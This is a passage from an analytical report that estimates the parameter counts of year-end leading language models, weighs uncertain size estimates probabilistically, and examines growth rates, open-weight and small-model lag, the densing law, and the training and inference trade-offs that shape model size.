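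If the rule also excluded models with a waiting list, T5 would be the leader of 2020, which would raise the number of small leaders to three of nine (33%). Choosing Megatron-Turing NLG instead of Gopher for 2021 would lower the number of leaders below 500 billion parameters by one. Choosing GLaM would lower both that number and the number below 1 trillion by one.

The count below 100 billion parameters is robust, because only choosing T5 as the leader for 2020 would change it. The count below 500 billion is fragile, because it could change with the entries for 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The count below 1 trillion depends mainly on the entries for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

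### Giving an uncertain year a probability

Counting o1 as either above or below 500 billion parameters hides how close the case is. A better method is to estimate each leader's probability of being below the threshold and add up the probabilities. A leader with a 30% chance of being below it adds 0.3 to the count.

The calculation requires an assumption about errors, usually that they are lognormal. This means the logarithm of the true size follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the estimate, so the true size is as likely to be double the estimate as half of it.

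GPT-4o is an example at the 500-billion threshold. Erdil estimated that it has 200 billion parameters and said he could easily be off by a factor of 2. The threshold is 2.5 times his estimate, or 1.32 doublings above it. If we treat a factor of 2 as one standard deviation, that is 1.32 standard deviations. About 91% of a bell curve is below that point, so the probability that GPT-4o is below the threshold is 0.91.

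In the first version of the paper, Li estimated 720 billion parameters, with a 90% band that extends a factor of 3 either way. A 90% band reaches 1.645 standard deviations from the center, so one standard deviation is a factor of 3^(1/1.645), or 1.95. The threshold is 0.55 standard deviations below the estimate, so the probability that the model was below the threshold is 0.29.

| Estimate for GPT-4o | Error | Chance of being below 500 billion |
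|---|---|---|
| 200 billion (Erdil) | Factor of 2 as one standard deviation | 0.91 |
| 200 billion (Erdil) | Factor of 2 as a 90% band | 0.98 |
| 720 billion (Li, first version) | Factor of 3 as a 90% band | 0.29 |
| 390 billion (Li, revised version) | Factor of 3.2 as a 90% band | 0.64 |

The revised figure of 0.64, which replaces the 0.29, is the best of these. Erdil's 0.91 falls to 0.63 if GPT-4o's ratio of total to active parameters is twice GPT-4's.

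The chance that a model was below a given size depends on how certain the size estimate is, as well as on the estimate itself. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database of models by confidence. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, the 90% bands extend a factor of 3 either side of the estimate for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. An estimate of 200 billion parameters would give a 0.91 chance of being below 500 billion with the first grade, 0.74 with the second and 0.67 with the third, moving closer to one half as the estimate becomes less certain. Epoch bases the grade on the least certain of three numbers (training computation, parameters and training data), so the parameter count can be more certain than its grade suggests.

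None of these probabilities applies directly to a year-end leader. GPT-4o led Arena until early December 2024, when Gemini-Exp-1206 replaced it. The figures apply to o1 only if it has the same parameters as GPT-4o. Thompson estimates that o1 has about 200 billion parameters and cites Erdil as independent support, but Erdil's figure was for GPT-4o.

### The weighted counts

The next table applies the method to the recent leaders. Several entries involve judgment. For GPT-4, for example, the table gives the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters an 80% weight and Li's much lower estimate 20%.

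| Leader | Below 500 billion | Below 1 trillion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023, benchmarks) | 8% | 15% | Leaks, with some weight on Li's test |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023, Arena) | 15% | 48% | Li's test |
| o1 (2024, benchmarks) | 47% | 75% | 70% chance that it is as large as GPT-4o |
| Gemini-Exp-1206 (2024, Arena) | 29% | 47% | Even odds that it resembles Gemini 2.0 Flash or 2.5 Pro |
| GPT-5.2 (2025, benchmarks) | 40% | 75% | Li's test |
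| Gemini 3 Pro (2025, Arena) | 5% | 15% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extra uncertainty |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, benchmarks) | 2% | 10% | Fable 5, with extra uncertainty |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026, Arena) | 10% | 20% | Judgment |

Adding the leaders of 2018 to 2022, whose sizes are public, gives these totals:

| Total parameters | With benchmark leaders | With Arena leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 billion | 2.0 of 9 (23%) | 2.0 of 9 (22%) |
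| Below 500 billion | 5.0 of 9 (55%) | 4.6 of 9 (51%) |
| Below 1 trillion | 6.8 of 9 (75%) | 6.3 of 9 (70%) |
| Below 10 trillion | 8.9 of 9 (99%) | 8.9 of 9 (99%) |

The weighted counts from the two sets of leaders are closer together than the simple counts, because near-even cases are split between the two sides. The true count is still uncertain. If the errors are independent, there is a 29% chance that exactly four of the benchmark leaders had fewer than 500 billion parameters, a 48% chance that five did and a 24% chance that six or more did. But the errors are probably related, because the entries for o1 and GPT-5.2 both rely on Li's test. If that test generally underestimates the size of OpenAI's models, both entries are wrong in the same direction.

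Li wrote, in reply to Benjamin and Lawrence, that he should have reported a range instead of a single number. He listed the results of scoring the first version of his test in a dozen ways, and the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. Since all of these are above 1 trillion, the choice of scoring method hardly affects whether OpenAI's 2026 models are counted as above that size, but it could affect whether they are counted as above 10 trillion.

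### Counting active parameters

Four of the nine benchmark leaders (44%) were probably small by active parameters, twice as many as by total parameters. BERT-Large and T5 are small by both measures, which are equal for dense models. The other two, o1 and GPT-5.2, are probably small only by active parameters. If o1 has 390 billion total parameters and the same share is active as in GPT-4, about 49 billion are active. GPT-5.2 would have between 17 billion and 58 billion active parameters if its ratio of total to active parameters matched those of recent open-weight models, which range from 11 to 33.

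If Fable 5.2 is as large as Li's estimate for Fable 5, it would have between 106 billion and 318 billion active parameters by the same conversion. The low end of that range is only slightly above 100 billion. GPT-4 used at least 222 billion per token, according to the leaks. PaLM, a dense model from 2022, is the only leader that probably had more than 500 billion active parameters, so eight of nine leaders (89%) were below that size.

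This count is weaker than the count by total size because no developer has confirmed the design of any recent leader. If o1 were dense, for example, it would not count as small.

### Counting every model that took the lead

Counting only the leader on 31 December can leave out a model that led for months. In three of the nine years (33%), a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters took the lead at some point: BERT-Large in 2018, T5 in 2019 and Chinchilla in 2022. If o1-mini was also below that size and was ahead of o1-preview, 2024 would be a fourth such year (44%).

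The share of years overstates how long small models led. Chinchilla led for six days and o1-mini for about three months. Together, these periods make up about 4% of the time between GPT-3's publication in May 2020 and early December 2026. Without o1-mini, the share is about 0.25%.

For a threshold of 500 billion parameters, the count rises to six of nine years (67%). Chinchilla adds 2022, and 2024 probably counts because both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led that year. If Sonnet has 400 billion parameters, give or take a factor of 2, and the errors in the two models' size estimates are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them was below 500 billion. No estimate exists for some of the models that led briefly in 2026. Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index in July, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists its parameter count as undisclosed.

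### How often the leader was also the largest model

If only dense models count as rivals before 2023, the benchmark leader was the largest known model in 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023, which is five of the nine years (56%). The year 2026 would be a sixth (67%) if Fable 5.2 has more than the 3 trillion parameters that Musk gave for Grok-4. Li's estimate for Fable 5 implies a 58% chance that it does. Counting the sparse Switch-C as a rival removes 2022, because PaLM had only a third as many parameters.

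The clear exceptions are 2021, 2024 and 2025. In 2021, Gopher had about half as many parameters as the largest dense model. In 2024, o1 was smaller than GPT-4 if it had as many parameters as GPT-4o. In 2025, GPT-5.2 probably had about a fifth as many parameters as Grok-4. By Arena ranking, 2025 may not be an exception, because the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, may have been about as large as Grok-4.

Relative size also depends on which estimates count as known. *How Language Models Have Scaled*, which uses Thompson's data, lists Claude Opus 4 at 6 trillion parameters. If that is right, Fable 5.2 was probably not the largest model in 2026. The figure is doubtful because it is far above Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.1, which is 847 billion, with a range that reaches only 2.7 trillion. The two models should be the same size, since Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as an update that changed only the later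 stages of training.

### How fast the leader has grown

The leader's size has grown in two bursts, probably with a drop between them. The table covers the benchmark leaders, on the assumption that o1 is as large as GPT-4o.

| Period | First leader | Last leader | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | BERT-Large, 340 million | GPT-3, 175 billion | 23-fold growth |
| 2020 to 2023 | GPT-3, 175 billion | GPT-4, 1.8 trillion | 2.2-fold growth |
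| 2023 to 2024 | GPT-4, 1.8 trillion | o1, 390 billion | 78% decline |
| 2024 to 2026 | o1, 390 billion | Fable 5.2, 3.5 trillion | 3-fold growth |

Only the first rate uses published sizes at both ends. The last two depend heavily on o1's size. If o1 has 1.3 trillion parameters, as its own score on Li's test suggests, the decline was 29% and the later growth was 1.6-fold a year. The Arena leaders don't show whether there was a drop, because nobody knows the size of Gemini-Exp-1206.

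Erdil calculated in December 2024 that the earlier trend would have produced models with close to 10 trillion parameters by then. Two years later, the best estimates of the leaders' sizes are still below that. From 2020 to 2026, the leader's size grew about 20-fold, or 65% a year. The computation used to train leading language models has grown far faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

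### Why Omdia found growth of only 5% a year

The market research firm Omdia published a much lower growth rate in April 2026. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* reported Omdia's finding that the parameter counts of the largest frontier models had grown by about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported the same figures.

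Omdia's announcement does not list the models behind the figure, but the largest model at the start of the period was probably Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Growth of 5% a year for five years adds up to 28%, which would bring Switch-C's size to 2.0 trillion, close to the leaked size of GPT-4. The same growth from Megatron-Turing's 530 billion would put the largest model of 2026 at under 700 billion, although the open-weight Kimi models have about 1 trillion. Switch-C also fits the earlier period, since it had 145 times as many parameters as T5.

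In a 2025 Omdia e-book, the firm's analyst Alexander Harrowell wrote that nobody had released a larger model since GPT-4. That leaves out GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model, and Grok-3, which Musk later said had 3 trillion parameters.

The growth rate since 2021 changes greatly with the models at either end:

| What the series follows | 2021 | 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
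| Largest model, ending at GPT-4's size | Switch-C, 1.6 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 2% |
| Largest model, including Grok-4 | Switch-C, 1.6 trillion | 3 trillion | 13% |
| Largest model, starting from a dense one | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | 3 trillion | 41% |
| Year-end leader | Gopher, 280 billion | Fable 5.2, 3.5 trillion | 65% |

Omdia's 5% a year is therefore a plausible figure for the largest models, but it starts from a sparse model that never led the rankings. For the best model of each year, 65% is the better estimate, though it is also rough. The band for Fable 5 alone allows a range of about 30% to 110%, and starting from GLaM instead of Gopher would lower the central figure to 24%.

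## How close small models come to the leader

No year-end leader since 2020 has had fewer than 100 billion parameters. In 2025 and early 2026, the best downloadable small models trailed the overall leader by roughly six to twelve months. Small models that companies sell without releasing the weights have sometimes come much closer.

### The best open-weight model of each year

Open-weight models are the best place to start because their exact sizes are known. No single ranking covers all five years, so some of these choices involve judgment.

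| Year | Best open-weight model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | BLOOM | 176 billion | 176 billion | No |
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | Yes |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | No |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | No |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | No |

One of the five (20%) was small, two (40%) had fewer than 500 billion parameters, and four (80%) had fewer than 1 trillion. By active parameters, three of the five were small, and Kimi K3 is only 4 billion above the cutoff.

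BLOOM was one of the ten most accurate models in Stanford's HELM evaluation. Meta's OPT, with 175 billion parameters, could equally be the entry for 2022. If models were ranked by their scores on exam questions, the entry might instead be Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that Google had trained to follow instructions. The number of small models would then rise to two.

Mixtral ranked first in 2023, ahead of larger models. One of them, Falcon 180B, was an open-weight model with almost four times as many parameters and had come out three months earlier.

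The entry for 2024 depends on a model released in the last week of the year. On 13 December, Erdil named Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B as the best open-weight models, based on the Artificial Analysis index. Both are dense and did better overall than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 came out on 26 December, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes it as the best open pretrained model at the time. If the year had ended two weeks earlier, a 70-billion-parameter model would have had at least a share of first place.

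At the end of 2025, three open-weight models, none of them small, were nearly tied on Epoch AI's index: DeepSeek-V3.2 had 146.5 points, Qwen3-235B-A22B had 145.8 and Kimi K2 Thinking had 145.6. The Kimi model belongs to a family with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Choosing it as the year's leader would lower the number of leaders with fewer than 1 trillion parameters from four to three.

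The sizes for 2026 come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Among the other open models with a firm parameter count, DeepSeek V4 Pro is the closest to Kimi K3 in size, and Li lists it at 1.6 trillion parameters. This report omits the size of Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model because sources conflict on it. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index and ranked fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It was about four points behind the leader, and it also became the first open-weight model to take first place on Arena's separate ranking for web development. Another open-weight model may have passed it since July, but that would change the count of small models only if the new model had fewer than 100 billion parameters.

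The best open-weight model grew 60-fold in three years, from Mixtral to Kimi K3. Open-weight developers got closer to the overall leader in that time, but with much larger models.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

Epoch AI measured how far small models trail the leader, counting as small only those that fit on one gaming graphics card. It used NVIDIA's RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, and later the RTX 5090, with 32. Compressed to about 4 bits, each parameter takes up 0.54 bytes on average. Some memory must stay free for the text the model is processing and for other software, so the older card has room for about 28 billion parameters and the newer one for 40 billion.

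For each of four measures, Epoch drew one trend line through the best small models and another through the best models of any size. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag of small models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
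| Arena score | 12.4 months |

When the data end in August 2025, the best small model was Qwen3 30B-A3B, which scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December, and the new leader, GPT-5, scored 69. On Arena, GPT-5 led the Qwen model by 79 points, so Arena's formula predicts that voters would prefer GPT-5 in 61% of direct comparisons.

The small models were improving faster on Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leaders. If both trends continued, a small model would catch up in spring 2027. But part of the faster improvement came from the small models getting bigger. The first one in the data, from August 2023, has 13 billion parameters, and the best one in 2025 has about 30 billion. Models limited to 100 billion parameters can't keep growing like that.

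Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the study measured. The study's size limit excludes models with 40 billion to 100 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.3 70B, so the best model below 100 billion may be closer to the leader than the best one that fits on a graphics card.

#### The lag in 2026

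Epoch AI's study contains no models from 2026, but its capabilities index allows a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on the index. The best model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 156.6. The leading model had passed 144.9 by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, so Qwen 3.5 Flash was about ten months behind.

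Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closing a gap of 11.7 points also takes ten months. But the interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash's score runs from 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months shorter or longer. The best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

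Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* seems to show faster progress, but its comparison isn't limited to small models. The best model that runs on a MacBook Pro went from 10 to 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index in 24 months, but the laptop has enough memory for GLM-4.6, which has more than 300 billion parameters. Gemma 4 26B, which is small, scored 31.

### The highest places small models have reached

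According to Google, its Gemma 3 27B entered Arena in ninth place in March 2025. That is the best clear result on a major ranking in 2025 or 2026 for a model known to be small. On the Epoch index, Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked 25th at best, because at least 24 models that were already out had higher scores.

A closed model, OpenAI's o3-mini, probably did better. When it was released at the end of January 2025, it was apparently second on the Epoch index, one point behind o1. Li estimates from a factual-recall test that o3-mini has 62 billion parameters. His interval implies about a 75% chance that it has fewer than 100 billion, though the chance is lower if the model declined to answer many questions whose answers it knew. OpenAI's o1-mini may have led the index in autumn 2024, so the two models together suggest that small models were very close to the top for several months.

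OpenAI's mini models have since fallen further behind its full-size ones:

| Mini model and release | Epoch score | Full-size model | Epoch score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 141.6 | o1 | 142.7 | 1.1 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 146.9 | o3 | 147.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 145.6 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) | 148.7 | GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 7.4 |

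The first two gaps are too small to show which model is better, but the last is about half a year of progress at the average pace. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and some, such as o4-mini, may have well over 100 billion parameters.

One plausible explanation is that reasoning models were new in late 2024. OpenAI sold a small reasoning model three months before the full o1. For a while the new technique mattered more than size, but size began to matter again once every large model could reason.

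### The densing law

The best-known argument for the future of small models is the "densing law", which holds that models need fewer and fewer parameters for the same performance. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size.

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to perform equally well. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 10 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 30 billion has a density of 3.

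To find effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues first trained six reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model finds the correct answers to test questions more probable. They then fitted the formula

loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four symbols are constants to estimate. The reference models were too weak to score well on real tests, so the team used stronger models to fit a second curve from loss to test score. Running both curves backwards turns any score into an effective size, on the assumption that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens.

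They applied this to 29 open-weight models released since February 2023, using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The first Llama model had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density at any given time doubled about every 3.3 months, though Li uses a doubling time of 3.5 months. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work.

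For example, MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the four-month-older Mistral 7B with about 35% of its parameters.

#### Objections to the measured rate

The choice of 1 trillion training tokens probably exaggerates the growth. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and extra data lowers a model's loss. The reference model can't use extra data, so it needs more parameters to match a lower loss. However large N becomes, the reference model's loss can't fall below the second term of the formula, b × D^(−β). As a real model's loss approaches that floor, its effective size goes to infinity. Training the same network on more text can therefore produce a large jump in density.

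The reference curve is also extrapolated from models with at most 800 million parameters to models dozens of times larger. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers overfit their models to popular benchmarks, which inflates those models' density. Benjamin and Lawrence call the law very suspect but don't explain why.

Other measures of efficiency have grown more slowly than a doubling every 3.5 months, which is an elevenfold gain per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. AIMultiple, a technology research site, found that its measure of "intelligence density" only doubled in 2026. That measure combines active parameters, training computation and price, so it is weak evidence about parameters alone.

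#### What the law implies for a 70-billion-parameter model

Even the high rate means less than it may seem to. The table shows how large a model built with the methods of December 2026 would have to be to match a future model with 70 billion parameters. The last column shows how long it would take for that size to reach 3.5 trillion parameters, Li's estimate for Claude Fable 5.

| Density doubles every | After one year | After two years | Time to match 3.5 trillion |
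|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months (Xiao and colleagues) | 870 billion | 10.8 trillion | 19 months |
| 3.5 months (Li's figure) | 750 billion | 8.1 trillion | 20 months |
| 12 months (for comparison) | 140 billion | 280 billion | 5.6 years |

If the law held, a 70-billion-parameter model could match today's leader in the summer of 2028. The speaker Ahmad Osman, as reported by AI Engineer (2026), expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, to fit on a 32-gigabyte card by late 2027. Epoch puts the limit for such a card at 40 billion parameters, so his forecast implies that the number of parameters needed for the same capability halves every 4.3 months, a pace similar to the law's. He calls this forecast conservative. Even if he is right, the small models of late 2027 will only match an open-weight model from mid-2026 that was not the leader even then.

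### Why higher density does not put small models in the lead

The densing law compares new small models with old large ones, whereas a ranking compares models available on the same day. If better data and methods double every model's density, a 3.5-trillion-parameter model still has 50 times the effective size of an equally dense 70-billion-parameter one. The small model can lead only if it is more than 50 times as dense as the large one.

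Small models have some advantage in density. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B performed very well but did not have the highest density, because developers can rarely afford to train the largest models as well as possible. But the advantage would have to be enormous to make up for a large gap in size. A 70-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 has an effective size of 210 billion. A 3.5-trillion-parameter model would fall behind it only if its density were below 0.06, which is in the range of the first Llama model from early 2023.

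In practice, large models have improved along with the small ones. The scores below come from Epoch AI's study of consumer graphics cards.

| | Best small model | Best model overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, June 2024 | 36 (Gemma 2 27B) | 54 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 18 |
| GPQA Diamond, July 2025 | 74 (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 87 (Grok 4) | 13 |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2024 | 20 (Gemma 2 27B) | 30 (GPT-4o) | 10 |
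| Artificial Analysis index, August 2025 | 53 (Qwen3 30B-A3B) | 69 (GPT-5) | 16 |

On GPQA Diamond, the small models gained 38 points and the leaders gained 33. The leaders were already near the maximum score, so they had less room to improve. On the broader index, the gap between the small models and the leaders grew by 6 points, even though the small models more than doubled their score.

A company can use better methods to build a stronger large model, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2. Moonshot AI also reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than in the previous generation, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

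Small models can match the leader once a test becomes so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks. Publishers of rankings, such as Artificial Analysis, limit this effect by adding harder tests. A small model has a more realistic chance of leading when its developer applies a new technique to it first, as may have happened with o1-mini. Such a lead lasts only until someone applies the technique to a larger model.

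### Reasoning improves at a fixed size, but factual recall does not

The densing law also fails for one kind of ability. Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and asked whether newer models recall more obscure facts than older models of the same size. He fitted the formula

accuracy = constant + 0.149 × log10(size in billions) + c × months,

where c is the monthly improvement at a fixed size. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, c would be 0.149 × log10(2) / 3.5, or about 1.3 percentage points a month. The actual estimate was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement at all.

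Taken at face value, 0.13 points a month is equivalent to making a model 1.3 times larger each year. The top of the interval is equivalent to making it 1.8 times larger. Both are far below the elevenfold annual gain that the densing law implies.

Li also checked how fast scores on better-known tests rose at a fixed size, using results that developers had published:

| Test | Open-weight models | Change per month at a fixed size |
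|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 points |

Scores rose faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. A 33-billion-parameter model from one year would score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond than a model of the same size from the year before, but hardly any higher on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. The SimpleQA result is weak evidence on its own because it comes from only ten models, but it agrees with Li's much larger sample.

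The finding on factual recall is more solid than Li's size estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence, whose corrections sharply lowered his first estimate for GPT-5.5, also tried to overturn this result. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the reasoning versions, left out the models Li had used to sort the questions, and scored the answers with and without the floor. In every test, the monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, since Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover the recall of rare facts.

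#### Which rankings favour small models

Small models should therefore come closest to the leader on tests of mathematics, logic and programming, and remain furthest behind on tests of knowledge. By Li's formula, a typical 70-billion-parameter model scores about 53% on his test, while Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. Closing that gap would take 17 years at 0.13 points a month, and nearly seven years even at the top of the interval for that rate.

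Most major rankings reward both reasoning and factual knowledge. Small models may lag longer on Arena because visitors can ask about anything, which favors broad knowledge. But the tuning of small models for benchmarks could also explain the difference. The top two models on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 also did best on the company's separate knowledge test. A small model that reasoned as well as they do would still lose points on tasks that require facts it hasn't stored.

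#### Whether search tools close the gap

Search could remove most of a large model's advantage on single facts that are easy to look up, such as when a museum opened, because a model with a search engine doesn't need to have memorized them. Li's results can't show how much, because he tested what models had memorized and excluded published scores that developers had obtained with search.

Search helps less when a model lacks the knowledge to choose the right query. A programmer who has never heard of a certain kind of bug won't search for its name, and a model with the same gap won't either. Looking up many facts during a long task also takes time and adds chances for error. On a ranking that allows search, large models can use it too, so a small model would narrow the gap on factual questions but would still need to match them at everything else.

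## What makes the leading model larger or smaller

Large models have continued to outperform small ones released at the same time. But the leading model's size probably fell by more than three quarters between GPT-4 and o1, then rose again. Companies choose a model's size to suit their training budget and the cost of running the model, which depends heavily on the memory of their chips.

### The training budget

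The formula used earlier to compare Gopher and Chinchilla also works for mixture-of-experts models if it counts only active parameters:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

On a fixed computing budget, a developer who makes the model larger has to train it on less text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used rule for balancing the two. Under their rule, a developer whose budget grows tenfold should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. If the budget grows 100-fold, Kaplan's rule gives a model 30 times as large, and Hoffmann's gives one 10 times as large.

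The Chinchilla results imply about 20 tokens per parameter. For a dense model with N parameters, the budget is then 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so

best size = √(budget / 120).

A budget of 10²⁴ operations gives a model with 91 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. A budget of 10²⁶ gives 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

The same formula shows how oversized the dense models of 2020 and 2021 were:

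| Model | Actual size | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |

All three best sizes are below 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 and Gopher led in 2020 and 2021, so those years might have had small leaders if OpenAI and DeepMind had known the later rule. The absence of small leaders since 2020 is therefore slightly weaker evidence. But 100 billion parameters is the best size for a dense model only when the compute budget is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are already around 2 × 10²⁵. A company with a modern budget would need a reason other than this rule to build a small model.

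### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

Both rules leave out the cost of using a model, which is a reason to make it smaller. A trained model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes, so a model with half the active parameters costs about half as much to run. A developer can make up for the smaller size by training on more text than the amount set by the Chinchilla rule, which researchers call overtraining.

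Suppose a company is choosing between a model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens, and one with 200 billion. Suppose the smaller model needs 30% more training computation to reach the same quality, which is plausible for a first halving of the parameter count. It would then train on about 21 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. The table gives the total computation for training and use, in units of 10²⁵ operations.

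| Tokens processed in use | 400 billion active | 200 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 14 trillion | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 trillion | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 trillion | 82 | 42 |

A service that processes a trillion tokens a day would recover the extra cost of training the smaller model in about two weeks. For a research model that few people use, the larger version is cheaper. Companies can't keep halving a model's size indefinitely, though, because each halving requires more extra training than the last, and below some size no amount of training text lets the smaller model match the larger one.

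Developers can predict the results of overtraining fairly well. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It predicts the loss of two larger runs using only runs that took at least 300 times less computation. One of the larger runs trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens, the usual 20 per parameter. The other trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, 32 times as many per parameter. By the budget formula, the second run took about a third more computation than the first, but its model needs a fifth as much computation to run.

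Meta made the same choice at a larger scale with its Llama models. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, more than seven times as many.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation also lets a company sell a smaller model. The simplest form is to have a large model write a high-quality dataset and train the small model on it. More complex methods use the large model's internal states, or the probabilities it gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token it writes. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models.

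Distillation sets no fixed limit on size, because a company can use a better large model as the teacher to train better models of every size.

Synthetic data has a similar effect even without a separate teacher model. A developer can use computation to produce and check each training token, for example by generating many solutions to a problem and keeping the correct ones. This raises the total computation used for training without adding parameters or training tokens.

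### How reasoning affects size

Before reasoning models, a chatbot was fast enough if it wrote faster than people could read. A model that writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one has to be much faster, because a 500-token answer requires 5,500 tokens. The user would wait 100 seconds for that answer at GPT-4 Turbo's top speed of about 55 tokens per second, and 37 seconds at GPT-4o's top speed of 150. The answer would cost 33 cents at the original GPT-4's price and 5.5 cents at GPT-4o's.

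Speed matters in training too. Developers teach reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A round can't finish until the model has written its attempts, so a fast model can go through more rounds than a slow one in the same few months.

In 2024 this training raised scores much more than a larger network did. The evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the main phase of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that reinforcement learning does not affect this measure. He is the Kaplan of the 2020 rule and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version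 of the Epoch index, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

As expected of the largest model, GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four, but it scored 12 points lower than o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

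GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which also supports the common belief that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. This evidence is weak because GPT-4 has nearly the same loss. If the chance that o1 and GPT-4o have the same number of parameters rises from 70% to 80%, the chance that o1 has fewer than 500 billion parameters rises from just under one half to just over.

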